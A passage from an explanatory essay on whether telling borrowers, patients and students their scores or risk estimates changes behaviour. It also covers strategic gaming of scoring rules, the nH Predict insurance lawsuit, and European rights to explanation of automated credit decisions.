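The last column shows the effect if the whole improvement came from the extra 8.1 per cent of borrowers who viewed the page because of the emails. For overdue accounts, this is 0.73 / 8.13 = 0.090, or 9.0 percentage points. That would cut these borrowers' rate of late payment by about half, which is a large effect to expect from one web page.

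The calculation also assumes that the emails affected people only by getting them to look at their score. But an email from a lender may also remind people that they owe it money, even if they never look. Homonoff and colleagues tried three versions of the email and found no difference between them, but all three came from the lender, so the comparison cannot rule out a reminder effect.

A survey one year into the experiment tested what borrowers understood. Among those without emails, 51.5 per cent could give the correct range for their score, and the emails raised this by 7.1 percentage points. The emails also reduced the share who overestimated their score from 10.8 per cent to about 7.4 per cent. But borrowers who got the emails were no better at identifying which actions improve a score. Most respondents already knew this, and more than 90 per cent answered correctly for every action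 but one. So the page seems to have corrected people's beliefs about their own scores without teaching them much about credit. Fewer than 1 per cent of borrowers answered the survey, and those who did had higher scores than the rest, so the others may have known less.

The effect on late payments was largest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years. The effect on credit scores lasted longer. Homonoff and colleagues had only the data that lenders report to a credit bureau, so they could not tell whether borrowers had paid these bills by using up savings or neglecting other bills.

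### When looking may do harm

Nobody seems to have repeated the Sallie Mae experiment directly. The closest later study, *Can Facing the Truth Improve Outcomes?* (Fong and Hunter, 2021), found that seeing a credit report helped some people and harmed others.

Fong and Hunter studied a website that gives more than 15 million Americans a free credit report each month. The company had randomly sent users different versions of its emails, and some versions brought more people to the site. By comparing the versions, Fong and Hunter could estimate how viewing the report affected people who looked only because of the email they received. Viewing it raised later scores by 9 points on average for people whose scores had been steady or rising, but lowered them by a further 23 points for people whose scores had been falling.

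Fong and Hunter's study suggests that bad news can discourage people, but its estimate of a 23-point loss is unreliable. Removing a bankruptcy from someone's file raises their score by only 10 to 15 points, according to research that Homonoff and colleagues cite. The website also recorded a new score only when a user came back, and the people who returned may have differed from those who didn't. When Fong and Hunter left out everyone who had received more than one of the test emails, the loss was no longer statistically significant, though the sample was also much smaller.

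Credit research also gives better evidence that people avoid bad news. A fall in credit score from 500 to 499 looks worse than a fall from 499 to 498, although both are one point. Fong and Hunter used this difference to compare people with nearly identical finances, and found that those whose scores had dropped below a round hundred were less likely to check their next report. An operator that publishes its estimates and waits for people to look will therefore tend to miss those who are doing badly.

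In an earlier trial in Boston, text messages also raised some people's credit scores and lowered others'. Bracha and Meier (2014), in *Nudging Credit Scores in the Field*, recruited people on low to moderate incomes at a free tax-preparation centre. Everyone had a short session with a credit adviser, and some then received monthly texts with their score range, their financial goal and a reminder to pay on time. The texts raised scores by 23 to 24 points among people who started below 584, made no difference to those between 584 and 671, and lowered scores by 17 to 18 points among those above that range. Only 247 people had a score both at the start and a year later, so each of these groups was small.

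Personal information may still work better than general information. J-PAL's *Are Information Disclosures Effective in the Credit Card Market?* describes a trial of seven messages with 167,190 credit-card customers in Mexico. According to Homonoff and colleagues, the only message that changed how customers used credit was a warning that their own credit score was low.

### Telling people their health risks

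Doctors often use a calculator to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke from their age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other facts. *Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention* (Bakhit, Fien and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 randomised trials in which researchers told people their risk. The table shows the main combined results. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

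| Outcome | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct idea of own risk | odds ratio 2.31 | 1.63 to 3.27 |
| Reported improvement in diet | odds ratio 1.50 | 1.21 to 1.86 |
| Started or kept to preventive medicine | odds ratio 1.45 | 1.00 to 2.11 |
| More physical activity | odds ratio 1.05 | 0.91 to 1.21 |
| Stopped smoking | odds ratio 1.00 | 0.65 to 1.54 |
| Blood pressure | 1.67 mmHg lower | 0.63 to 2.70 |
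| Cholesterol | 0.10 mmol/L lower | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Overall risk score after 6 to 12 months | 0.27 lower | 0.09 to 0.45 |

The largest effect is on how accurately people judge their risk. If 40 in 100 people would otherwise have judged it correctly, an odds ratio of 2.31 means about 61 would. The effect on the risk itself is much smaller. The trials used different scores, but if the score is a percentage, a fall of 0.27 would mean about three fewer heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 people over the period it covers. That could be worthwhile across a whole country, though few patients would notice it.

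Those modest gains may not come from the number alone. In 22 of the 62 trials, people received other help, such as counselling, exercise sessions or follow-up appointments. Bakhit and colleagues also found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

People's stated intentions were a poor guide to what they did. Hearing their risk did not make people more likely to say they would change their diet, but more of them later reported having changed it. More people also reported taking preventive medicine, but doctors did not clearly prescribe more of it. These two results come almost entirely from different trials, so they do not necessarily conflict. Still, some patients may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

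Many people still misjudge their risk after being told what it is. In *From Misperception to Prevention*, a Hungarian study of 200 people, everyone received written feedback, and some also discussed it individually or in a group. A year later, 50.5 per cent had a realistic idea of their risk, up from 39.0 per cent. The discussions made no significant difference. Because everyone received feedback, the study cannot show how much of the improvement the feedback caused.

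Clinics have also tried turning the percentage into a "heart age", so that a 50-year-old might be told they have the heart of a 60-year-old. *Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication* (Bonner, Batcup and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier review that found no clear evidence that telling people their heart age changes their behaviour. Bakhit and colleagues describe another review in which heart age made people more aware of their risk but no more inclined to change how they lived.

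Genetic risk is a harder test, because people cannot change their genes. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016) combined 18 trials in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*. The trials did not support some researchers' expectation that a personal DNA result would motivate people more than other warnings, or others' fear that it would make them fatalistic.

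Quitting rates did not clearly change in six trials with 2,663 smokers (odds ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35). Physical activity did not change either. Any effect on diet was small and may have been zero. People who learned that they had a risky gene variant generally did not act differently from those who learned that they did not have one. The only exception was in one Alzheimer's disease trial, where people with the risky variant were more likely to report taking medicines to reduce their risk.

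Hollands and colleagues rated most of this evidence as low quality. In six of the 18 trials, the comparison group received another kind of risk estimate, so those trials tested what a DNA result adds to ordinary risk information. The review covers trials up to February 2015. Eight years later, Law, Sultan and colleagues (2023) still described the results of earlier reviews as mixed in *Advancing the communication of genetic risk for cardiometabolic diseases*.

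Neither large review contains much evidence about anxiety. Hollands and colleagues found no increase, but only three of their trials measured anxiety and two measured depression. The only psychological result that Bakhit and colleagues could combine was "decisional conflict", which covers how uncertain and ill-informed people feel about a choice. It fell after people heard their heart risk, so they felt surer about what to do, but this measure doesn't show whether they felt calmer.

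### Explanations of a particular decision

People can see where they stand from a score or risk, and an explanation is supposed to help them understand why. Experiments on explanations for patients and borrowers are fairly rare, partly because much of the medical research focuses on clinicians. Barbosa and colleagues, for example, define explainability by what physicians can understand.

Some experiments measure only how people feel about a decision. In 2018 Binns and colleagues asked people to judge the fairness of automated decisions in imagined cases, including loan applications and insurance quotes. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person could compare several styles. A real applicant usually gets one letter, so they have nothing to compare it with.

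Warren, Keane and Byrne measured both how people felt about explanations and how well they understood a program's decisions in *Features of Explainability* (2022). Their 127 participants tried to predict whether a simple program would judge that a person had drunk too much to drive. Some saw counterfactual explanations, some causal ones (a statement of what had led to the result), and others no explanation. People predicted better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but no better than with causal explanations. They still found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations and trusted them more. A lender that chose the explanation customers found more satisfying would pick counterfactuals, although its customers would understand the decisions no better.

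The participants also understood categories more easily than quantities. That could be a problem for credit advice, where the useful changes are often to quantities, such as using 50 per cent of a credit limit instead of 80.

In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa and colleagues also measured choices, by having people decide on insulin doses with advice from a program. Explanations that stated the rule behind the advice slightly improved people's understanding of the program, but explanations that gave similar past cases did not. Neither kind led to better decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Explanations had the same effect on clinicians in some of the studies described earlier, and patients managing an illness at home are less likely to have someone with them who will notice the mistake.

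None of these experiments followed a refused borrower to a second application. To test recourse properly, researchers would tell some refused applicants only the lender's main reasons, tell others the same reasons plus a change that would lead to approval, and record who later gets a loan and repays it.

The Sallie Mae data offer a rough substitute, because the reason codes differed in usefulness. Some were about things the borrower could change, such as late payments, while others were about things like the length of their credit history. Emails reduced late payments by 0.9 percentage points among borrowers with at least one usable reason, and by 0.4 points among those with none. Supporters of recourse would predict this pattern, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the 0.4-point effect is only weakly significant. Borrowers with usable reasons also had different credit histories,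 and Homonoff and colleagues did not assign the reasons at random.

### What might make feedback work

Tutoring is a good setting for feedback. A student's rating changes within minutes, the next exercise is free and already on the screen, and new feedback follows every answer. Each of these conditions could explain why some information changes behaviour and some does not, but only the repetition of feedback has been tested in an even roughly direct way.

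People may be more likely to act when their effort quickly improves the estimate, but no study compared a fast-moving estimate with a slow one while keeping everything else the same. Heart-risk information had more effect than genetic information, possibly because medicine can lower blood pressure and cholesterol within weeks, while a genetic risk never changes. But a responsive estimate is evidently not enough, because people who learned their heart risk were no more likely to stop smoking, even though stopping would improve the estimate in most heart-risk calculators. A responsive estimate may not always be necessary, since people in Boston with middling credit scores started paying more reliably even though their scores did not rise within the year. Bracha and Meier suggest that good payment takes longer than bad payment to affect a score.

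Whether seeing the model helps people act may depend on whether they know the next step and can afford it. The borrowers who answered the Sallie Mae survey mostly knew what improves a credit score, so ignorance was not their main obstacle, but cost may have been. The minimum payment on a credit card is typically 1 to 4 per cent of the balance. The applicant in the earlier scorecard example owed $8,000, so the minimum would be $80 to $320 a month, but they needed $3,000 to get approved. In the Sallie Mae experiment, late payments fell, but the share of their credit limits that people used did not change significantly. The health results look similar, since taking a pill is easier than giving up smoking.

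The Boston trial does not fit this pattern. The texts helped people with low scores reduce their debts but had no measurable effect on how promptly they paid. These people had discussed a debt target with an adviser, which may have made reducing debt, the harder step, seem manageable.

Recommending the same next step to everyone can also harm some of the people it is meant to help. A credit-builder loan is a small loan meant mainly to give the borrower a record of repayment. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2022) reports a randomised trial in which these loans had no effect on credit scores on average. Some people gained, but others who already had loans fell behind on them, apparently because the new payment was more than they could manage.

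People may see their next step most clearly when they learn exactly how one action will affect their record. *What If borrowers were Informed about Credit Reporting?* describes two experiments in China in which warning borrowers that a public credit registry would record their repayment reduced defaults by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The effect was far larger than that of the Sallie Mae emails, although the outcomes and countries differ. The warning concerned a payment the borrowers already owed, and it did not include a credit score or an explanation of one.

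The 37,393 borrowers left out of the table above received emails for only three quarters. A year after the emails stopped, their rate of late payment was 0.35 percentage points lower than that of borrowers who had never received any, while the rate for borrowers still getting emails was 0.51 points lower. Homonoff and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects and suggest that people may have made one lasting change, such as setting up automatic payments. But the 0.35-point effect does not differ significantly from zero either, so the benefit may have faded once the emails stopped. Further reminders brought new people to the page in the second year, but those people showed no significant improvement in late payments.

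This is weak evidence about the effect of repetition in tutoring, where each new rating follows new work by the student. A quarterly email about a score that has hardly changed gives the borrower little new information.

### Who benefits

In the credit studies, the effects differed between people, but who gained varied from study to study. At Sallie Mae, the emails helped borrowers with starting credit scores between 600 and 638 the most. Their rate of late payment fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 for everyone else. Borrowers below 600 benefited much less, perhaps because most of their overdue accounts were already at least 90 days late. In Boston, the people with the lowest scores gained the most, whereas on the free-report website, people with low and falling scores lost the most.

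Differences in the help people received may explain part of this disagreement. The people in Boston had just gone through their credit report with an adviser, while the website's users mostly saw bad news on their own. If so, a lender should offer advice along with a low score. But the groups also differed in age, income and reasons for taking part, and nobody has tested the explanation by giving only some people an adviser.

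Health information seems to help people somewhat more if they are not yet ill. In the heart-risk trials, diet and the use of medicine improved most clearly among people without heart disease. People with heart disease may already have changed what they could or been taking the medicines.

Personality and reading skill may matter too, as they seemed to in the small study of the tutor that explained its hints. The large credit and heart-risk studies did not report results by reading ability or skill with numbers. A lender or hospital would have to test its explanations with weaker readers to know whether they work for that group, and measure what those readers do as well as whether they like the explanations.

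## What happens when the operator and the person want different things

When a student acts on a learner model by practising fractions, the student, the teacher and the tutor's designers all get what they want. A borrower may raise their credit score in a way that leaves the lender worse off, because the borrower wants the loan whether or not they are a good risk. Insurers have a more direct conflict with their members, because they save money on each day of treatment they refuse to cover. These conflicts affect what people do with an explanation and which explanations an operator has reason to give.

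### Two ways to gain 40 points

Computer scientists call the borrower's side of this problem *strategic classification*. A lender announces a rule, applicants change their inputs in response, and the lender then judges them on the changed inputs. In the version that Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use, each person chooses new inputs x′ to maximise

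f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and c is the cost of moving from the current inputs x to x′, as a share of what approval is worth. People therefore make the lowest-cost change that gets them approved, provided approval is worth more to them than that change costs.

The applicant with 250 points on the invented scorecard needs 280, and can gain 40 by cutting their card balances from $8,000 to $5,000. They could pay off $3,000 by working extra shifts, or move $3,000 to a partner's card, which the lender doesn't check. Suppose approval is worth $600 to the applicant, and the lender makes $300 when a borrower repays and loses $4,000 when one defaults.

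| | Pay off $3,000 | Move $3,000 to a partner's card |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 40 | 40 |
| Cost to the applicant | $400 | $100 |
| Applicant's net gain | $200 | $500 |
| Risk of default afterwards | 6% | 8% |
| Lender's average result per loan | $42 profit | $44 loss |

Either change is worth making, but moving the balance leaves the applicant $300 better off than paying it down. A self-interested applicant who is told only to "reduce your card balances" therefore has reason to choose the change that costs the lender money.

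### When a rule rewards real effort

A lender would like a rule under which paying off debt is the applicant's best choice. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when such a rule exists. Its main example is a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score.

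Suppose a student's grade combines a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If the test counts for 80 per cent of the grade, cheating adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 marks to the grade and studying adds 2, so a student who cares only about the grade will cheat. If the two scores count equally, cheating and copying each add 1.5, and studying still adds 2. Studying is the best choice as long as neither score counts for more than two-thirds of the grade.

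Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 mark to each score. A student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare. No choice of weights can then make studying worthwhile. In general, the teacher can find weights that work only if

(test marks from studying / test marks from cheating) + (homework marks from studying / homework marks from copying) ≥ 1

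With 2 marks an hour the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and with 1 mark it is 2/3. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any rule under which better scores never hurt can get students to study, a simple weighted sum can too.

On the scorecard, paying off the $3,000 and moving it have the same effect on the inputs, and moving it is cheaper. The lender can't solve that by changing the points, so it needs another input that improves only when people pay off debt, such as the household's total debt.

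The result assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each input and that people respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who, like most borrowers, may not fully understand the rule or how the inputs affect one another.

### Who pays for the lender's defences

A lender that can't add an input may raise its cut-off instead. Suppose people can gain at most 40 points by moving balances, at a cost of $2.50 a point. A cut-off of 320 then restores the lender's old standard, because nobody with an honest score below 280 can reach it. But an applicant with an honest score of 290, whom the lender used to approve, must now spend $75 to gain 30 points or lose the loan.

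Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* as the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to be accepted. They proved that it always rises when an institution makes its decisions more accurate by raising the cut-off to counter gaming. Disadvantaged groups can bear more of it. If people who can't use a partner's card pay $5 a point, the applicant with 290 points has to spend $150 instead of $75. Raising the cut-off again, to 330, would widen that $75 gap to $100.

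The proof treats whether someone will repay as fixed, so it counts every change of inputs only as a burden. If some applicants respond to the higher cut-off by paying off debt, some of that effort benefits both them and the lender. Milli and colleagues argue for a cut-off somewhere between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate, depending on what the decision is for.

### Disclosed scoring rules in Kenya

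Some lenders in Kenya use applicants' phone activity to decide on small loans. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) studied what happens when people know the rule behind such decisions. They gave 1,557 people in Nairobi an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what the app guessed about them. One weekly offer was up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, for using the phone like a high earner.

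In the early weeks they paid for single behaviours, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change them. In their model,

extra actions = payment per action / cost of changing that behaviour

The estimates imply that a typical person paid 1 US cent per action would send about 29 more texts a week (1 / 0.035) but make only two more calls (1 / 0.48). They would receive about one more call, since someone else has to make it. Patterns such as the average length of a call barely changed with payment.

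Björkegren and colleagues then compared an ordinary rule, based on whatever had best predicted a trait before anyone had a reason to change their behaviour, with a "strategy-robust" rule that allowed for how people would respond. For income, the strategy-robust rule cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, but cut the payment for each call made only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents. The researchers also randomly assigned people either to see the rule or to learn only which trait the app was meant to predict.

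The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the traits.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised the error by 23 per cent. If an operator moved from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one, the error would rise by 9.3 per cent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 18 per cent. Much of the increase from disclosure therefore came from relying on behaviour that people could easily fake.

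People who saw the rule also understood it well enough to use it. About 75 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39 per cent among people who did not see it. To make the rule easier to understand, the researchers stated payments in whole shillings, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. They also added sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn (online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

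The percentages are a poor guide to what disclosure would cost a real lender. The phone data explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, so paying everyone the average amount would have been almost as accurate as using the secret rule. People could also earn at most $10 a week, and a mortgage would be worth far more effort. On the other hand, a person's income or intelligence hardly changes in a week, so nearly every response counted as gaming, but some borrowers who learned a lender's rule would become better risks.

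### Students who game a tutor

Some students game a tutoring program by clicking through its hints until it gives them the answer, or by trying every option until one works. A lucky guess can raise a skill bar a long way, and the program may then set work the student can't do. In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues found that students who often gamed a mathematics tutor learned less than their classmates, though students who were already struggling may also have been more tempted to game it.

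The loss falls mainly on the student, so a designer can show the whole model with little risk. That changes if a school uses the skill bars for grades or to judge its teachers, because other people then rely on the inflated score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study, mention New York's high-school exit exams as a documented case of manipulation. For a lender seeking evidence on disclosure from education, exams like these are more relevant than practice exercises.

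### What operators gain from secrecy and from explanations

Lenders have honest reasons to keep a model secret, since applicants might game it and competitors might copy it. But secrecy works less well than it seems to. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone-based lender's approvals for several months, worked out the rule, and took $30,000 in a day. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how a system works over everyone else.

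Secrecy also hides mistakes that outsiders might catch if they could read the model, such as the permanent penalty for a past default described earlier.

An operator that does explain its decisions can often choose among several defensible explanations. Accepted feature attribution methods can differ on how much income and postcode each contributed to a decision, so a lender worried about a discrimination claim could choose the one that gives postcode the smaller share and truthfully say that it had used an accepted method. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a program can automate this kind of choice. Their program searched for simple rules that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but appeared fairer than the model.

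Other explanations calm people without helping them. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a meal-recommending program on 30 people and found that explanations with no real information seemed to produce about as much trust as genuine ones. The study was small, but it fits the results from tutoring, where explanations raised trust and did not clearly improve learning. An operator that judges its letters by how few complaints they cause will tend to choose soothing ones, which will also discourage people with good grounds to complain.

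This could matter a great deal in health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to cover mainly older people. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. If a more soothing refusal letter cut the appeal rate to 10 per cent, there would be 64,000 fewer appeals, and at the same success rate about 51,000 patients would go without care they could have won. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part.

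### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a federal lawsuit against the parent company, UnitedHealth Group, over an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

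According to Potter, a prominent critic of the industry, the plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can infer little about the other 99,800 refusals, and the many people who now quote a 90 per cent error rate go too far. But the insurer would have had to reverse fewer than one refusal in 500, which would give it little financial reason to improve its decisions.

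UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. According to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth, the subsidiary that built nH Predict, set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

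A target like that would make the tool's accuracy very hard to test. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave that day because they can't afford to stay, and the records will seem to confirm the prediction. The target would also limit what an explanation of the model could achieve. A patient might receive an accurate list of the facts behind a prediction of 19 days, but the list would not include the pressure on staff to treat the prediction as a limit.

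In February 2025, the judge allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims for breach of contract, as Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. Federal Medicare law displaced several of their other claims, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The judge later confirmed that the surviving contract claims cover only breaches of the plan's coverage terms, so the plaintiffs have to show that UnitedHealth broke its promises to members rather than that the algorithm was inaccurate. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that they paid premiums for a promised review of their claims and that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for it.

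On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of internal documents. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records of whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgement. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* takes the order as a sign that courts may make insurers disclose how such tools work.

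By then the plaintiffs had waited more than two years for those records, and people in their position may not have long to live. In July 2026 their lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace another named plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate.

The latest schedule, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, May 2026), gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to represent other members as a class. The case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to end anyone's care wrongly.

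Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. In a case against Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second.

### Which disclosures are risky

The risk of gaming depends mostly on how easily people can fake an input and whether the operator can check it. Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 paper describes what happened in Colombia after local officials learned the eligibility rule for a government programme. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget, and families reportedly hid their possessions. But a borrower can't easily fake five years of punctual payments, and a patient can't fake a broken leg on an X-ray.

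| What the operator discloses | How someone could misuse it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own data, with sources and dates | Dispute true entries in the hope that nobody checks | Low |
| The score, the cut-off and the main reasons | Look for a cheap way to improve the inputs named | Low for a payment record, higher for card balances |
| The full points table | Plan the cheapest route to approval | High if many inputs are easy to fake |
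| How the operator detects fraud | Avoid detection | High |
| Medical criteria for coverage | Exaggerate symptoms | Low if a clinician can examine the patient |
| Accuracy, appeal results and staff targets | None for the person described | None from gaming, though the operator may face criticism or a lawsuit |

The first two rows contain most of what an open learner model would add to a refusal letter. An operator can have good reason to withhold some information to prevent gaming, but that reason doesn't apply to a patient's own records or the share of appeals that patients win.

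Some criteria do harm because people know about them, even if nobody cheats. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare tool that counted a family's use of public services, including food stamps, towards its risk score. Eubanks argues that such a tool could lead families to avoid help they need for fear of being labelled high risk. Secrecy would not reliably prevent this, since families talk and may suspect the rule anyway. The agency would do better to stop counting the use of food stamps.

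## What borrowers and patients are entitled to be told

Showing people an estimate often changes little. Emails about credit scores reduced late payment by less than one percentage point, and people who learned their genetic risks mostly did not change how they lived. An operator that disclosed estimates only to improve outcomes could stop whenever a trial found no benefit. But some philosophers think operators owe people an explanation regardless, and laws in Europe and North America already require one in certain cases.

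### Why an operator might owe disclosure that changes nothing

One argument in learner modelling is that students have a right to see data about themselves, whether or not they learn from it. A student who looks only once has still exercised that right. This argument supports access to stored data and estimates, but it doesn't establish that anyone must explain how they led to a decision.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued for that further duty in 2022. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes her argument as resting on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. People need to know the rules beforehand so they can plan, and the reasons afterwards so they can object. The right protects an ability that can be worth having even when using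 it changes nothing. For example, a defendant is entitled to hear the charges however strong the evidence is.

Some critics answer that this would hold software to a higher standard than banks and public offices have ever met. Others, including Grote in earlier work, argue that ordinary people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret most explanations of algorithms. A borrower who receives a page of SHAP values can't use it to plan or object. The page may help only the lender, which can prove that it sent an explanation.

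This second objection is a good one, but it counts against unusable explanations more than against the duty to explain. If borrowers are owed an explanation so that they can advocate for themselves, a lender that sends one they can't use hasn't met its duty. Researchers could test whether an explanation is good enough by asking people to identify which facts affected the decision and spot a wrong one, without having to show that those people later repaid on time.

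The right to see one's data is less demanding. A patient may want a laboratory record that only a specialist can read, so that they can take it to one.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The leading ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued on 27 February 2025.

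An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing too low. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

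In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected CK's request to do so. CK went to court again. That court appointed an expert, who thought the agency had to give her at least:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
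- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value.

For the invented scorecard in the section on recourse, this would mean giving the applicant the whole points table. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

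The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which summarises the answer, the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

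The word "actually" excludes plausible reasons that played no part in the decision. This could be a problem for lenders who rely on feature attribution, because two lenders with identical models can name different inputs depending on how they fill in missing values. A plain-language description is also easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. The Vienna court had favoured the expert's list because someone could use it to verify what the agency said.

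The Court of Justice held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Companies can therefore no longer refuse access simply by calling a model confidential, though the person may still never see the formula.

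Earlier national rulings often required less disclosure. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that courts in several countries did not require companies to disclose enough for people to recalculate their scores, and that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the overall weights a model uses across all cases. Overall weights would poorly explain how the lender used one person's data. On the invented scorecard, for example, payment record carries the most points, 120 of 390, but the refused applicant lost none of them.

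### When a score counts as a decision

These GDPR rights apply mainly to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies could argue that they only calculate scores and that lenders make the decisions. If that argument succeeded, borrowers could be unable to get an explanation from either, because the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score.

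The Court of Justice largely closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that automated scoring is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. CK's case mattered because the ruling did not settle what the agency must then disclose.

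"Strongly" has no numerical definition. The score very probably counts as the decision if a lender's staff look at every application but refuse 99 of every 100 that fall below the agency's cut-off, and probably doesn't if they approve 40 of those 100 after reading the applicants' bank statements.

### Newer rights for European borrowers

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can then ask for human intervention and for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

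Article 18(3) requires the information a lender uses to be relevant and accurate, to concern the borrower's finances, and to be necessary and proportionate to the loan. This gives a borrower grounds to object to the use of a piece of information as well as to errors in it.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Courts have therefore had little chance to interpret the new rights. Górski points out that "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of equations. CK's case is the best available guide because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's.

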